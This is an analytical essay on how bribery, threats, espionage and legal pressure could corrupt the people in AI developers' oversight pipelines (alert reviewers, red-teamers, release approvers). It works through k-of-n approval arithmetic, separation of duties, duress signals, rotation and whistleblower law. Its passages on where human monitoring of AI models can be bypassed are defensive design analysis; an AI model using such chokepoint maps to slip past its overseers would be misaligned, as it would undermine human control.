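Governments and courts can also apply pressure, and much of it is legitimate. In October 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Later that month, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the agency was also demanding testimony from Anthropic executives, and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

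Such a demand isn't coercion in the sense that matters here, though an executive may find it frightening. The FTC is asking people to account for what their companies did, through a formal procedure that leaves a record. Recipients can have lawyers and ask a court to narrow or reject the demand. Coercion aims at a particular decision and punishes the person for making a different one. If an official made a private call and hinted at trouble for a reviewer unless a certain alert disappeared, that would be coercion, even if the official had the right to investigate the company.

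Lawful scrutiny can still affect decisions. A reviewer who expects to answer questions under oath may read the next alert more carefully, but may also stop writing down doubts because a lawyer could later read them aloud. An analyst could check which is happening by comparing the number of written objections staff recorded before and after a subpoena arrived. Anthropic has said that the probe could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company's filing also warned investors of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" over its position on AI safety. Because a company has an interest in describing regulation this way, the warning is evidence of Anthropic's concerns but not of improper conduct by anyone.

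US visa policy is harder to classify. In May 2025, the State Department announced visa restrictions on foreigners it considered responsible for censoring speech protected in the United States. That December, Reuters reported on a cable instructing consular officers to check whether applicants for H-1B visas, which many technology workers use, had worked in areas such as content moderation, fact-checking or online safety. They were told to refuse anyone they found responsible for, or complicit in, such censorship. The government presents the policy as a defence of Americans' free speech.

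The policy uses legal powers through an official process. But the penalty falls on the individual, who may have been following an employer's rules, and applicants abroad usually have little chance of getting a court to review a refusal. The policy also discourages a type of work rather than a single decision. An AI company's alert reviewers could plausibly count as working in "online safety", although the cable was aimed at work on speech. A reviewer on a work visa who fears the policy may hesitate to ban an account with a political following, which would make false passes more likely even if nobody threatened the reviewer directly. Keeping reviewers' names secret would not protect them from the policy, because applicants have to disclose their employment.

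Developers can also put legal pressure on outsiders. In October 2025, Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode said that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena from OpenAI for private messages. OpenAI had issued it in its litigation with Elon Musk and said it wanted to know whether Musk was supporting its critics. Parties to lawsuits routinely use subpoenas, and a judge can limit them, but an outside reviewer with a small budget might hesitate to publish a harsh report on a company that can send one. The analyst should find out who would pay such a reviewer's legal costs.

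### What developers say they defend against

Developers now talk more openly about espionage. According to Constantin's account of a Financial Times report, OpenAI has hired from the CIA and separates parts of its offices with "tented spaces" and turnstiles. Anthropic has recruited people from the US intelligence community to monitor its own staff, and told the newspaper it uses strict vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. The Korea Daily's *Silicon Valley* (2026) reports that companies such as OpenAI train employees to recognise honeypots, in which a spy uses romance or sex to gain influence over someone.

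Most of these measures are designed to stop secrets from leaving. Some would also help protect decisions, since an employee who can recognise a honeypot is better prepared whatever the spy wants. Others, such as turnstiles and monitoring for large file transfers, would do nothing to reveal that a reviewer has wrongly marked an alert as harmless.

In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 Security Standard, the rules it then used to protect its more dangerous models from theft, to exclude sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders. The company said it would still control most insider risk. It grouped the most capable insiders with the well-resourced state attackers that the standard already excluded, and said it would strengthen its protections as it prepared for the next level.

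Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, criticised the change because Anthropic made it about a week before activating the standard. He also read the exclusion as covering any employee with access to systems that process a model's weights, which could be a large part of the technical staff. The timing does look bad. The exclusion is easier to defend for the main danger the standard addressed, a model that could help people with basic technical training make known weapons, because a state that can recruit an Anthropic engineer has better ways to get such weapons.

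That defence doesn't apply to the people in an oversight pipeline. A state might bribe someone who reviews alerts to protect an account it uses for hacking, or threaten a tester so that a rival country releases a flawed model. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, so the exclusion reflects the company's position in 2025 and may not reflect its current one. An analyst at any developer should ask whether its current plans cover an employee who steals nothing but deliberately makes one wrong decision.

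### An illustrative ranking

This example scores four people at an imaginary developer. The annotator is a freelancer who works through a vendor, and two others label the same items. The biology red-teamer is a freelance scientist and the only person who tests for a certain viral danger. The alert reviewer is an employee who can close a case alone. The approver is a well-known executive whose signature alone can release a model.

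Each answer gets a score from 0 to 3, where 3 means most exposed. Exposure is the sum of the four scores. It is then multiplied by the damage one corrupted decision could do, rated from 1 to 3. All the numbers are invented for illustration and concern only false passes.

| | Easy to identify | Low pay for the decision's value | Hard for the company to trace | Poorly protected | Exposure | Damage | Exposure × damage |
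|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Biology red-teamer | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 9 | 2 | 18 |
| Alert reviewer | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| Release approver | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 15 |

The annotator and the red-teamer are equally exposed, but for different reasons. Annotators are paid little, and leaks like those at Scale AI and Mercor make them fairly easy to find. However, two colleagues can outvote a corrupted annotator, and repeated lone dissents would show up in the data. The red-teamer earns more but can report nothing, which leaves the company very little to trace. The approver is the easiest to identify and the hardest to corrupt unnoticed, because everyone knows who signed. The approver still ranks second overall because a single bad signature releases the model to users.

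Small changes in the assumptions alter the order. If the developer outsourced alert review to a company with low wages and poor security, the reviewer's scores might rise to 2, 3, 2 and 3, giving an exposure of 10 and a total of 20, the highest of the four. If the annotator were the only person labelling items about nerve agents, the damage might rise to 2 and the total to 18, equal to the red-teamer's. One more point for weak protection would also bring the approver to 18. Because the differences are so small, a developer should treat the red-teamer and the approver as roughly tied and not spend its whole budget on whichever comes first.

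Adding the scores also assumes that a strength in one area makes up for a weakness in another. That is reasonable for bribery, where a higher salary can offset a leaked name, but much less so for threats. To rank exposure to threats, the analyst can leave out the pay column, so that the annotator scores 6, the red-teamer 7 and the other two 4 each. Anyone who has already been threatened, or whose family lives under the control of a group they make decisions about, should go to the top of the list whatever their total.

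The table leaves out whether the attacker can check the result. This would make little difference to the scores for the annotator or the red-teamer, whose work outsiders rarely see, but it could matter a lot for the alert reviewer. A flagged user who bribes the reviewer may be able to tell within a day whether the reviewer has cleared them. A developer that scores its own staff could add a fifth column for this, and should fill it in separately for each type of alert, because an outsider can't see what happens to an alert about the company's internal agents.

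## Redesigning a pipeline so that no one person decides

Vetting and support can make an exposed person harder to corrupt, but a developer can also arrange the work so that corrupting one person isn't enough to decide the outcome. This also protects against honest mistakes, and nobody has to predict who will be corrupted. The most common arrangement is k-of-n approval, where an action goes ahead only if at least k of n named people agree.

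### How many people should have to agree

Under a k-of-n rule, a false pass needs k people to approve wrongly, and a false block needs n − k + 1 people to refuse wrongly, because that many refusals leave only k − 1 people who might approve.

If k of n people must approve, it takes k people to cause a false pass and n − k + 1 to cause a false block, so the two numbers always add up to n + 1. For a fixed n, raising k makes a false pass harder but a false block easier. Improving both requires adding people. For no one to be a chokepoint in either direction, both numbers must be at least 2, which requires n to be at least 3, so the smallest rule that works is 2-of-3.

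Suppose each approver has a 2% chance of failing in whichever direction an attacker wants, and that they fail independently. The chance that at least two of three fail is:

3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ = 0.0012

| Rule | Failures needed for a false pass | Failures needed for a false block | Chance of a false pass | Chance of a false block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One approver | 1 | 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 1-of-2 | 1 | 2 | 4% | 0.04% |
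| 2-of-2 | 2 | 1 | 0.04% | 4% |
| 2-of-3 | 2 | 2 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 3-of-3 | 3 | 1 | 0.0008% | 5.9% |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 3 | 0.008% | 0.008% |

Requiring everyone's approval gives each person a veto. That may be worth it when a false pass could kill people and a false block would only cause a delay of a few weeks. But an absent approver blocks the decision just as a refusal does. If each approver is independently unreachable 10% of the time, a rule that needs both of two approvers is stuck 19% of the time, and a rule that needs any two of three is stuck 2.8% of the time. A company whose approvals are often stuck will probably create an emergency route around them, and whoever controls that route may become a new chokepoint.

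Stopping a live model is more urgent than releasing one, so a developer could let any one of three people pause a model for a day but require two of them to extend the pause. One corrupted person could then wrongly block the model for at most a day, if the rules prevent that person from pausing it again the next morning.

The 2% figure is calculated as if corruption happened by chance, but an attacker will look for the cheapest people to corrupt. The earlier estimate of the smallest tempting bribe was $300,000 for a well-paid employee and $600 for a freelance annotator. Under a 2-of-2 rule, bribing two well-paid employees would cost at least $600,000. If the developer changed the rule to 2-of-3 by adding an approver paid as little as the freelancer, the minimum would fall to $300,600. A new approver should therefore be about as hard to corrupt as the existing ones.

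Needing two people also adds to the attacker's risk, since either could report the approach. If half of the people approached would report it, the attacker's chance of avoiding a report falls from a half with one person to a quarter with two.

### When several people fail together

Approvers rarely fail independently. Suppose that a tenth of each person's 2% risk comes from a common cause that corrupts all three at once. The common cause then has a 0.2% chance of occurring, and each person has a separate risk of about 1.8%. The chance that a 2-of-3 rule fails becomes:

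0.002 + 0.998 × (3 × 0.018² × 0.982 + 0.018³) = 0.0030

That is about 0.3%, two and a half times the figure for independent approvers. The common cause accounts for two thirds of it. Reliability engineers call this a beta-factor model. The one-tenth share is invented for illustration, so an analyst should try several values.

Adding approvers helps surprisingly little. A 3-of-5 rule with the same common cause fails 0.21% of the time, compared with 0.008% without it, and adding more approvers cannot bring the rate below 0.2%. Keeping three approvers and halving the common cause also gives 0.21%, so it helps about as much as adding two approvers and may well cost less.

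A shared manager is the most obvious common cause of failure among approvers. Choosing approvers from different departments helps against pressure from a department head, but every department ultimately answers to the chief executive. Protecting against pressure from the chief executive requires giving a vote to someone the chief executive can't dismiss, such as a director or an outside reviewer.

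Annotators at the same vendor get the same training and are exposed to the same data breaches. Using two vendors reduces the risk that one flawed training course or one breach affects every annotator, though the developer then has to reconcile the vendors' different labelling habits. The developer should also check that the vendors don't rely on the same freelancers or the same software, since attackers got into Mercor through software it used.

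A shared summary can undo the benefit of voting altogether. If all three approvers rely on one summariser, who also has a 2% chance of failing, the chance of a false pass is:

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0012 = 0.021

At 2.1%, this is slightly worse than having a single approver who reads the original evidence.

### Whether second reviewers catch mistakes

The calculations also assume that the second person really checks. Some of the best evidence on this comes from hospitals, many of which require two nurses to check high-risk medicines. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies of why nurses skip these checks and what might help. In observational studies, the share of doses for which nurses did the required check ranged from about half to almost all.

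Even a completed check may add little. In one study in the review, only about 1% of checks were fully independent. Other checks were "primed", meaning the second nurse already knew the first one's answer, and these brought no significant benefit. Zhao and colleagues also describe an earlier review that found three good-quality studies of double-checking. One linked it to significantly fewer errors, one found no link, and the third measured only how often nurses double-checked.

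Nurses skip or weaken checks because they are busy, no second nurse is free, or the medicine seems too safe to need checking. Each may also assume that the other is paying attention, and a junior nurse may hesitate to question a senior one. These reasons would also apply in an AI company. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* describes children's wards where two registered nurses had to sign for each medicine, and calls the process "performative at best". One nurse saw no reason to recheck an unchanged dose, because "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". An approver signing the tenth minor update to a model could easily think the same.

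Other evidence is more favourable. *Associations of person-related, environment-related and communication-related factors on medication errors*, an audit of public and private hospitals, linked double-checking to lower odds that an error would be harmful. The audit can't show that double-checking was the cause, since hospitals or wards that double-check may be more careful in other ways. The hospital evidence supports an independent second check but gives little reason to trust a second signature by itself.

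Zhao and colleagues recommend requiring independent checks only in higher-risk situations and providing enough staff to do them. Some studies found that training, reminders and barcode-based audits made nurses more likely to follow the rules, but the evaluations were few and inconsistent. AI developers can keep checks independent more easily than nurses, who often stand beside the same medicine, because software can easily hide one reviewer's answer from another until both have finished.

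Hospital studies concern honest mistakes, and a second person may affect bribery differently. Schickora, in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, used a standard laboratory corruption game to test the rule that two people must decide together. The rule increased corrupt behaviour. The team members exchanged messages while deciding, so they may have talked each other into it. Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, put the second person on the briber's side instead. This had no effect when people played once, but reduced bribes when they played repeatedly.

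Participants in a laboratory game don't risk prison or their careers, so we can't infer from either result how often two safety officials would collude. But Schickora's finding is a good reason not to assume that two people who decide together are twice as hard to corrupt as one. The k-of-n calculation applies to people who decide separately, so a developer has to design the work so that they do.

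### Designs that keep judgements separate

Separation of duties means that nobody both does a piece of work and approves it. For example, the engineer who writes a change to a filter doesn't authorise it, and the person who designs a test doesn't decide alone whether the model passed. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that more than one person authorise the deployment of a model, and that somebody independently verify that the deployed version is the authorised one. Without this check, an engineer could replace the model after it was approved. They also want more than one person to authorise changes to training datasets and to the filters that remove poisoned data.

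Banerjee and Aarne would go further and divide the work on filters among teams, so that one insider could not learn how to get past all of them. They acknowledge that this would slow the work, might make the filters worse, and would concentrate power in the few researchers who understood the whole system. One of those researchers could become a chokepoint. Banerjee and Aarne also warn that senior leaders can often override security controls, so an analyst should check whether the separation applies to executives too.

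Assigning reviewers at random makes it harder for an attacker to know whom to bribe. Suppose ten people can review a type of alert and an attacker has corrupted one of them. If the software picks a reviewer at random, the attacker's case reaches that person 10% of the time. If two reviewers must both clear the case, corrupting one is not enough, and an attacker who has corrupted two gets both of them in only one case out of 45 on average. Assigning the case only when the reviewer is ready to open it also leaves little time to find and threaten that person.

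Random assignment works less well against someone who can try repeatedly. A user with 20 flagged accounts and one corrupted reviewer would have an 88% chance of getting that reviewer at least once, unless the software recognised that the accounts were connected. Random assignment also needs a pool of interchangeable people. If only two chemists are qualified, an attacker can approach both. Late assignment suits a transcript that takes 15 minutes to read, but not a red-teaming project that takes three weeks. For longer work, the developer can instead keep confidential who was chosen. Whoever controls the assignment software also needs supervision, because they could send a case to a reviewer of their choice.

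Reviewers should record their conclusions before they discuss a case. The software can lock each answer and then reveal them all together. Discussion is still useful because one person may have noticed something the others missed. Reviewers should be free to change their answers afterwards, but the record should show who did and why. If colleagues repeatedly move towards one person's view, that person may effectively be deciding for the group. The main drawback is that every reviewer has to read all the evidence, even in cases where they would have quickly agreed.

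Sending raw evidence directly to approvers also gives them more to read, and an approver who receives thousands of pages may open only the summary. Spot checks are a weak remedy, because an approver who opens four of 40 results at random has only a 10% chance of finding the one that a summariser omitted. It would be better for each tester to send the approvers a signed conclusion of a few lines, with a link to the full results. The approvers can read all 40 conclusions in less than an hour and see whether the summary omits any. If a result is too sensitive for every approver to read, at least two should have access to it.

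Automatic escalation prevents one person from quietly settling a disagreement. Suppose two reviewers judge each alert separately, and the software sends it to a third whenever they differ. The majority decides, as under a 2-of-3 rule, but the third person reads only the disputed alerts. If the first two disagree 25% of the time, an alert needs an average of 2.25 readers instead of 3. The third reviewer should not know how the others voted, and should come from a pool, because one permanent tie-breaker would decide every disputed alert. Managers also need to avoid penalising disagreement, or reviewers will learn to guess what their colleague will say.

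An AI grader can cheaply give another opinion on every case. It doesn't get bored, and nobody can coerce it by threatening its family. Suppose it reads 1,000 alerts that human reviewers have marked harmless and disagrees with 5% of them. A second person would have 50 cases to reread, which is about two days' work. If the grader catches half of all wrong clearances and the second person recognises the mistakes, the chance that a dangerous case stays closed halves, from 2% to 1% in the earlier example.

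Ten graders that use the same model are closer to one opinion than to ten, because an input that fools one may fool them all. A grader closely related to the model it is judging may also share that model's flaws. The safest way to use a model grader is to let it reopen cases but not close them. A second person should have to approve changes to its instructions, because they could affect every grade.

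### Redesigning the five-person example

In the earlier example, G tested a model for a chemical danger, R attacked it to look for the same danger, S summarised their findings, A approved the release, and P could change the live model. Any one of P, A and S could cause a false pass, and any one of G, R, S and A could cause a false block. A developer could remove all these chokepoints with four changes.

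| Change, added to those above it | Can still cause a false pass alone | Can still cause a false block alone | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| G and R send their conclusions directly to A | A, P | G, R, A | A has more to read |
| Two of three approvers, A, B and C, must agree | P | G, R | Two more senior people have to read the evidence |
| A third tester, T, joins if G and R disagree, and the majority decides | P | Nobody | Disputed releases take longer |
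| A second engineer, Q, must approve P's changes | Nobody | Nobody | Urgent repairs take longer |

S can still write a summary, as long as the approvers can go ahead without it if it is late. P should still be able to restore an earlier approved version without anyone else's approval, since that is the quickest way to undo a bad change. Removing a safeguard should need Q's approval, even at night.

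If each person has an independent 2% chance of failing, the changes reduce the chance of a false pass from 5.9% to about 0.28%, and the chance of a false block from 7.8% to about 0.24%. If a tenth of each person's risk came from a common cause, the chance of a false pass would be 0.42%, and nearly half of that would come from the common cause. G, R and T therefore need different managers, and so do the three approvers.

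Adding T raises the chance of a false pass at the testing stage from 0.04% to 0.12%, because any two of the three testers can now cause one by failing, whereas previously both G and R had to fail. In return, neither G nor R can stop a safe model alone any more. A developer that cares far more about false passes than about mistaken delays could omit T. A vote also suits a difference of opinion better than a fact that somebody can check. If R has found a way to make the model give dangerous instructions, T should try to reproduce it, and two people who failed to find it should not be able to outvote R.

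The new arrangement involves nine people instead of five, and a small developer may not have nine who are qualified. Such a developer could start with the changes to S and P, which require only one extra person and remove two of the three false-pass chokepoints.

Whoever can change these rules could still be a chokepoint. The administrator of the approval software might be able to add a fourth account and vote with it, and a chief executive might replace two approvers on the morning of a release. Changing the list of approvers should therefore require at least as many signatures as a release, and the change should take effect only after the board has had time to hear of it.

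### Two-person rules in practice

The best-known two-person rule is the US military's, under which nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon. At least two authorised people must be present, each able to recognise an incorrect or unauthorised action. In a launch centre for land-based missiles, two officers have to turn their keys together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. A squadron has five such centres, and normally two of them must send the launch command, so a single crew can neither launch alone nor prevent a launch by refusing.

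The requirement that both people understand the task would be valuable in AI oversight. If an approver can't tell a good chemistry test from a bad one, their signature shouldn't count as a second opinion. But the nuclear rule has a large gap, because the US president can order a launch without anyone else's agreement. The officers confirm only that the order is genuine, so the rule mainly prevents unauthorised actions, and a bad decision by the authorised person can still go through.

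*Article 14*, the European Commission's official online text of that part of the EU AI Act, sets a two-person rule for high-risk remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces in a crowd. An organisation using such a system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. With two verifiers this is a 2-of-2 rule, so a false match leads to action only if both people wrongly confirm it, but either person can prevent action on a correct match.

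The rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Those are some of the settings where a false match can do the most harm. The rule is also not yet in effect, because the EU postponed the obligations for this category of high-risk systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The rule covers decisions about the people a system identifies, and doesn't require a second opinion when a developer tests or releases a model.

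AI developers already use two-person rules to protect model weights. In May 2025, Anthropic listed "two-party authorization for model weight access" among more than 100 security controls. OpenAI lists "multi-party approval" among its protections for unreleased weights, without specifying how many people must agree. Both rules mainly defend against theft.

Neither company has published a similar general rule for safety judgements. The closest equivalent is Anthropic's requirement that the chief executive and the RSO both decide on a risk report. No published rule at either company requires two people to agree before someone marks an alert harmless, accepts a red-teamer's report that a model is safe, or changes a grading prompt. The companies may have undisclosed internal rules. If they have none, a reviewer may be able to dismiss evidence that a model is dangerous without a colleague's permission,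 even though an engineer needs that permission to copy the model. Closing an alert is an action in software, much like opening a protected file, so requiring approval from a second account should be technically easy. The second reader's time would be the larger burden.

Anthropic recommends much stronger controls for the whole industry once AI can automate AI research. It says developers will then probably need to limit the ability of all staff, "up to and including the company's CEO", to get around the rules on internal use. Anthropic does not promise to meet this standard regardless of what competitors do. At that stage, it plans to keep central logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for concerning behaviour by people as well as models. These logs could reveal a corrupted decision afterwards, but they would not require a second approval beforehand.

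Anthropic has already changed one arrangement that relied heavily on a single person. Under its May 2025 policy, staff could anonymously report suspected breaches to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). Anthropic promised to protect them from retaliation and to create a way to take complaints about the RSO to the board. But the RSO received other complaints and also kept the board informed, so an RSO might have been able to bury a report.

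Under the July 2026 version, staff can choose who receives their report, and the options include the RSO and at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. If the report concerns the RSO's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic also now promises the board quarterly updates on all reports of possible breaches, including unsubstantiated ones. Previously it promised regular updates on substantial cases and overall trends.

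The new rule lets employees choose who receives a report, so the RSO is no longer an unavoidable chokepoint. But an employee who reports only to the RSO still depends on the RSO to act. If every report automatically went to two people, both would have to fail to act for it to be lost. The policy also doesn't specify who writes the quarterly updates, and a single author could leave something out. Only complaints about the RSO are guaranteed to reach a board member. A complaint about the chief executive might reach only people whose careers depend on the chief executive, unless the employee knows to go to the board directly.

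## Protecting those who remain decisive and testing the result

Some decisions will rest on one person even after a redesign. Perhaps only one available chemist can judge a nerve-agent result, or a government agency will show its classified findings to only one employee, or an engineer has ten minutes at night to decide whether to shut a model down. The developer has to make that person harder to corrupt and check that these protections work.

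Before accepting that nobody can share a decision, the developer should look for partial help. A second chemist who is too busy to join every project might reread one transcript in five. A colleague can review a shutdown the next morning, because the company can switch the model back on. An agency that won't release its findings may have a second cleared employee who can read them.

### Matching protection to pressure

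Personnel security aims to reduce the harm that trusted people can do. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) divides it into measures taken before an organisation trusts someone, measures taken afterwards, and foundations such as governance and culture. The paper is mainly about AI systems that might betray an organisation, but it draws on long experience with people, and Martin once headed the UK government's authority on personnel security. Martin and Mercer report that most known insiders turned against their organisation after joining it, so checks at hiring come too early to catch them. They also call the evidence on insider risk "flimsy", which is why the third column below contains so little.

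| Measure | Pressure it addresses | Evidence that it works | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting before access | Impostors; existing debts or ties to an attacker | Thin, with few reliable predictors | Delay; lost applicants |
| Aftercare, meaning checks and support after hiring | Bribery or threats that begin later | Fits when most insiders turn; hardly tested | Staff time; intrusion |
| Pay and job security | Bribery; fear of losing work | Mixed | Higher wages |
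| Conflict-of-interest rules | Legal financial or personal influence | Little | Fewer eligible experts |
| Legal and physical protection | Threats; lawsuits | Mostly practical experience | Lawyers; home security |
| Duress signal | Threats | Almost none | False alarms; drills |
| Concealed identity | Targeted bribery and threats | Indirect | Less accountability |
| Tamper-resistant logs | Bribery; cover-ups | Sound in principle, untested on AI reviewers | Privacy; storage |
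| Rotation | Long-running bribery | Laboratory experiment | Lost skill |
| Protection from retaliation | Pressure from the employer | Little from AI companies | Investigations |

Vetting can confirm a person's identity and qualifications, but it is much worse at predicting betrayal. Martin and Mercer mention evidence linking traits such as narcissism to a slightly higher risk, but a slight link is of little use when betrayal is rare. Suppose one employee in 1,000 will betray the company, and a personality test flags 80% of such people and 5% of everyone else. Among 1,000 employees, the test would flag about 51, and about 50 of them would be innocent. A developer should therefore vet for false identities and undisclosed ties, but not use personality tests. It should also vet a freelancer who decides alone as carefully as an employee, and do this itself rather than leave it to a vendor.

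Aftercare means regularly asking people whether anything has changed, such as new debts, a threatening message or a relative in trouble abroad. They will answer honestly only if they won't automatically lose their job for it. They should therefore talk to someone outside their line of management who can offer practical help, such as an emergency loan or a temporary change of duties. In 2023, as Martin and Mercer note, the UK's National Protective Security Authority widened its definition of an insider to anyone who has, or once had, authorised access. Under that definition, aftercare applies to everybody, so inviting someone to a meeting doesn't imply that they are under suspicion. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency likewise advises organisations to help troubled employees early as well as watch for misconduct.

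Higher pay doesn't reliably prevent bribery. After Ghana roughly doubled police salaries in 2010, the economists Jeremy Foltz and Kweku Opoku-Agyemang found that officers on its highways took more money from lorry drivers. Under the earlier formula for the smallest tempting bribe, salary hardly matters if nobody ever checks a reviewer's decisions, which may be one reason raises fail. Job security can also go too far. A freelance red-teamer needs a contract that the developer can't end because of an unwelcome finding, but if the developer could never end it, a corrupt red-teamer wouldn't risk losing the contract by taking a bribe.

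Conflict-of-interest rules deal with influence that is legal. Ditz and colleagues recommend clear definitions and mandatory disclosure. For a sole expert, the definition should cover shares in the developer or its competitors, job offers, and the employer of a partner or close relative. In a small field, strict exclusion can rule out many of the qualified people. If ten people in the world can judge a certain virology result and six of them have consulted for AI companies, a developer might do better to use one of the six, record the connection, and have one of the other four reread the most important conclusions.

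A threatened person needs help before anybody has proved the threat. Facebook's moderators in Kenya said their employer first accused them of inventing the threats against them. A developer can avoid this by agreeing in advance to provide a lawyer, security at home or a temporary move on request. Freelancers and outside reviewers need the same promise in their contracts, including cover for legal costs. The lawyer should act for the individual, because the pressure might come from the developer.

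A duress signal lets a threatened person appear to obey while alerting others. Someone who reviews alerts might have a second password that opens the system normally but also notifies a response team. The reviewer closes the case as ordered, and a colleague quietly reopens it. If the attacker is the user under review, suspending the account at once would reveal that the reviewer had asked for help. The team could instead leave the account open for a few hours, block dangerous answers and get the reviewer to safety. This doesn't work for a model release, because the reviewer would have to release the model to appear to comply. The company could instead apply a routine technical hold to every release, so that a delay doesn't reveal a call for help.

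There is very little evidence on whether such signals work. When the US Federal Trade Commission studied emergency codes for cash machines in 2010, it found that no bank had ever deployed them. The number of false alarms is easier to estimate. If 40 people have a signal and each sets it off by accident once every four years, the team will answer ten false alarms a year and may start to respond slowly. At least two people should receive each signal, one of them outside the sender's line of management, so that no single recipient becomes another chokepoint.

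### Anonymity, surveillance and rotation

Keeping a reviewer's name secret makes bribery and threats harder, but it also stops outsiders from noticing that the reviewer is unqualified or has a conflict of interest. Colombia and Peru faced this problem in the 1990s, when they used "faceless judges" to protect their courts from drug traffickers and guerrillas. In 1999 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled against Peru's version, partly because defendants could not know who was judging them or assess the judge's competence.

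A developer can reduce the conflict by hiding reviewers' names from the public while letting a few people know them. Each reviewer signs with a permanent code, so a colleague can notice that Reviewer 14 closes an unusual number of cases from one region. Two people inside the company and an outside auditor hold the list that connects codes to names, and the auditor checks qualifications and conflicts. Codes offer little protection in a tiny field, because if everybody knows the country's two specialists in a subject, they can easily guess who "Chemist B" is. Approvers need bodyguards more than anonymity, because the public has a strong interest in knowing who released a model.

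A developer can monitor a person's decisions or the person's life, but logs of decisions are easier to justify. A useful log records who opened a case, which evidence they read, what they decided, and every later change. To make it tamper-resistant, the software can add to each entry a short digital fingerprint calculated from that entry and the one before. Anyone who alters an old entry then has to recalculate every later fingerprint, and an auditor who holds a recent copy will see the difference. Ditz and colleagues point out that people who can alter logs can hide what a bribe or threat made them do, so reviewers should not be able to edit the log. Even with a perfect log, an auditor can't tell whether a reviewer gave a false reason at the time.

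Watching bank accounts, travel or private messages might catch a bribe that a decision log would miss, but it would also expose a great deal about people who have done nothing wrong. Martin and Mercer suggest using AI to look for unusual behaviour among staff. Like the personality test, this will mostly flag innocent people, because betrayal is rare, so a flag should lead to a conversation rather than a punishment. Heavy surveillance can also make employees less willing to mention a debt or a threat, and aftercare depends entirely on their doing so. A reasonable compromise is to ask for financial disclosure only from the few people who decide alone, tell them so before they accept the post, and have someone outside their management hold the information.

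Rotation has better experimental support than most of these measures. Klaus Abbink tested it in a laboratory bribery game after Germany's federal government adopted it as an anti-corruption policy in 1998. Pairing officials with a new briber in each round led to smaller bribes and fewer harmful decisions than keeping the same pairs. A briber who expects to deal with a different official next time has less reason to bribe the current one.

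But a new reviewer is also worse at the job. If it takes three months to learn to read agent transcripts well, a reviewer spends a quarter of a one-year posting learning, and half of a six-month one. Overlapping postings reduce this loss. A developer with only one expert can't rotate that person but can bring in a different visiting specialist each year to reread a sample of the expert's work.

### What the law protects

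Whistleblower laws mainly protect people from their employer. The most directly relevant is California's SB 53, signed in September 2025. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that the act protects all employees who report violations of it. Employees who report a catastrophic risk that involves no violation are protected only if they are "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Someone who reviews alerts or a staff red-teamer would probably count, but the boundary is unclear, and the protections apply only to employment contracts under California law.

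A large developer must give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. It must send each person who makes a report a monthly update, according to the statutory text published by FindLaw. It must tell covered employees about their rights, through a permanent workplace notice or in writing at least once a year. Officers and directors receive quarterly summaries, except anyone whom the report implicates, as Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains. This exception helps when a report implicates the RSO or chief executive. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and employees who suffer retaliation can sue for damages, a court order and their legal fees.

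The law leaves large gaps for the people most exposed to pressure. Early drafts mentioned contractors, but San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that the final law leaves out many job roles. A freelance biologist who is the only person to test for a viral danger may therefore have no protection under it. The threshold is also high, because the act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An employee worried about one violent user, as at Tumbler Ridge, would probably have to rely on other laws. These provisions also don't stop outsiders from threatening employees.

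Developers can use the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter gives examples of a healthy risk culture, including telling staff about the whistleblower policy every year, not retaliating against people who give authorities information about systemic risks, and giving risk assessors enough independence. Because these are only examples, a developer could adopt some and omit others. The EU's Whistleblower Directive is binding and was due to cover breaches of the AI Act from August 2026. It also protects contractors and self-employed workers, so a freelance red-teamer in Europe may be better protected than one in California.

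A developer can write the same rights into its contracts with freelancers, vendors and outside reviewers without waiting for legislation, and can let them use the internal channel. An analyst should check whether those contracts contain confidentiality clauses that would discourage reporting.

### Testing the people and the map

Seeded cases test whether reviewers are paying attention. Airports insert images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags for this purpose. A developer can add invented transcripts to the queue of real alerts, once at least two experts have agreed on the answers. The cases have to look ordinary, and reviewers should know that the company uses them but not which ones they are.

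Small tests are weak evidence of a reviewer's accuracy. A reviewer who gets 20 seeded cases right could still miss up to about 14% of similar cases (at 95% confidence, by the same formula as for Anthropic's staff survey). With 60 correct answers, the limit is about 5%. Seeded cases are also nearly useless against bribery, because a corrupt reviewer can answer all of them honestly and lie only about the case somebody has paid for.

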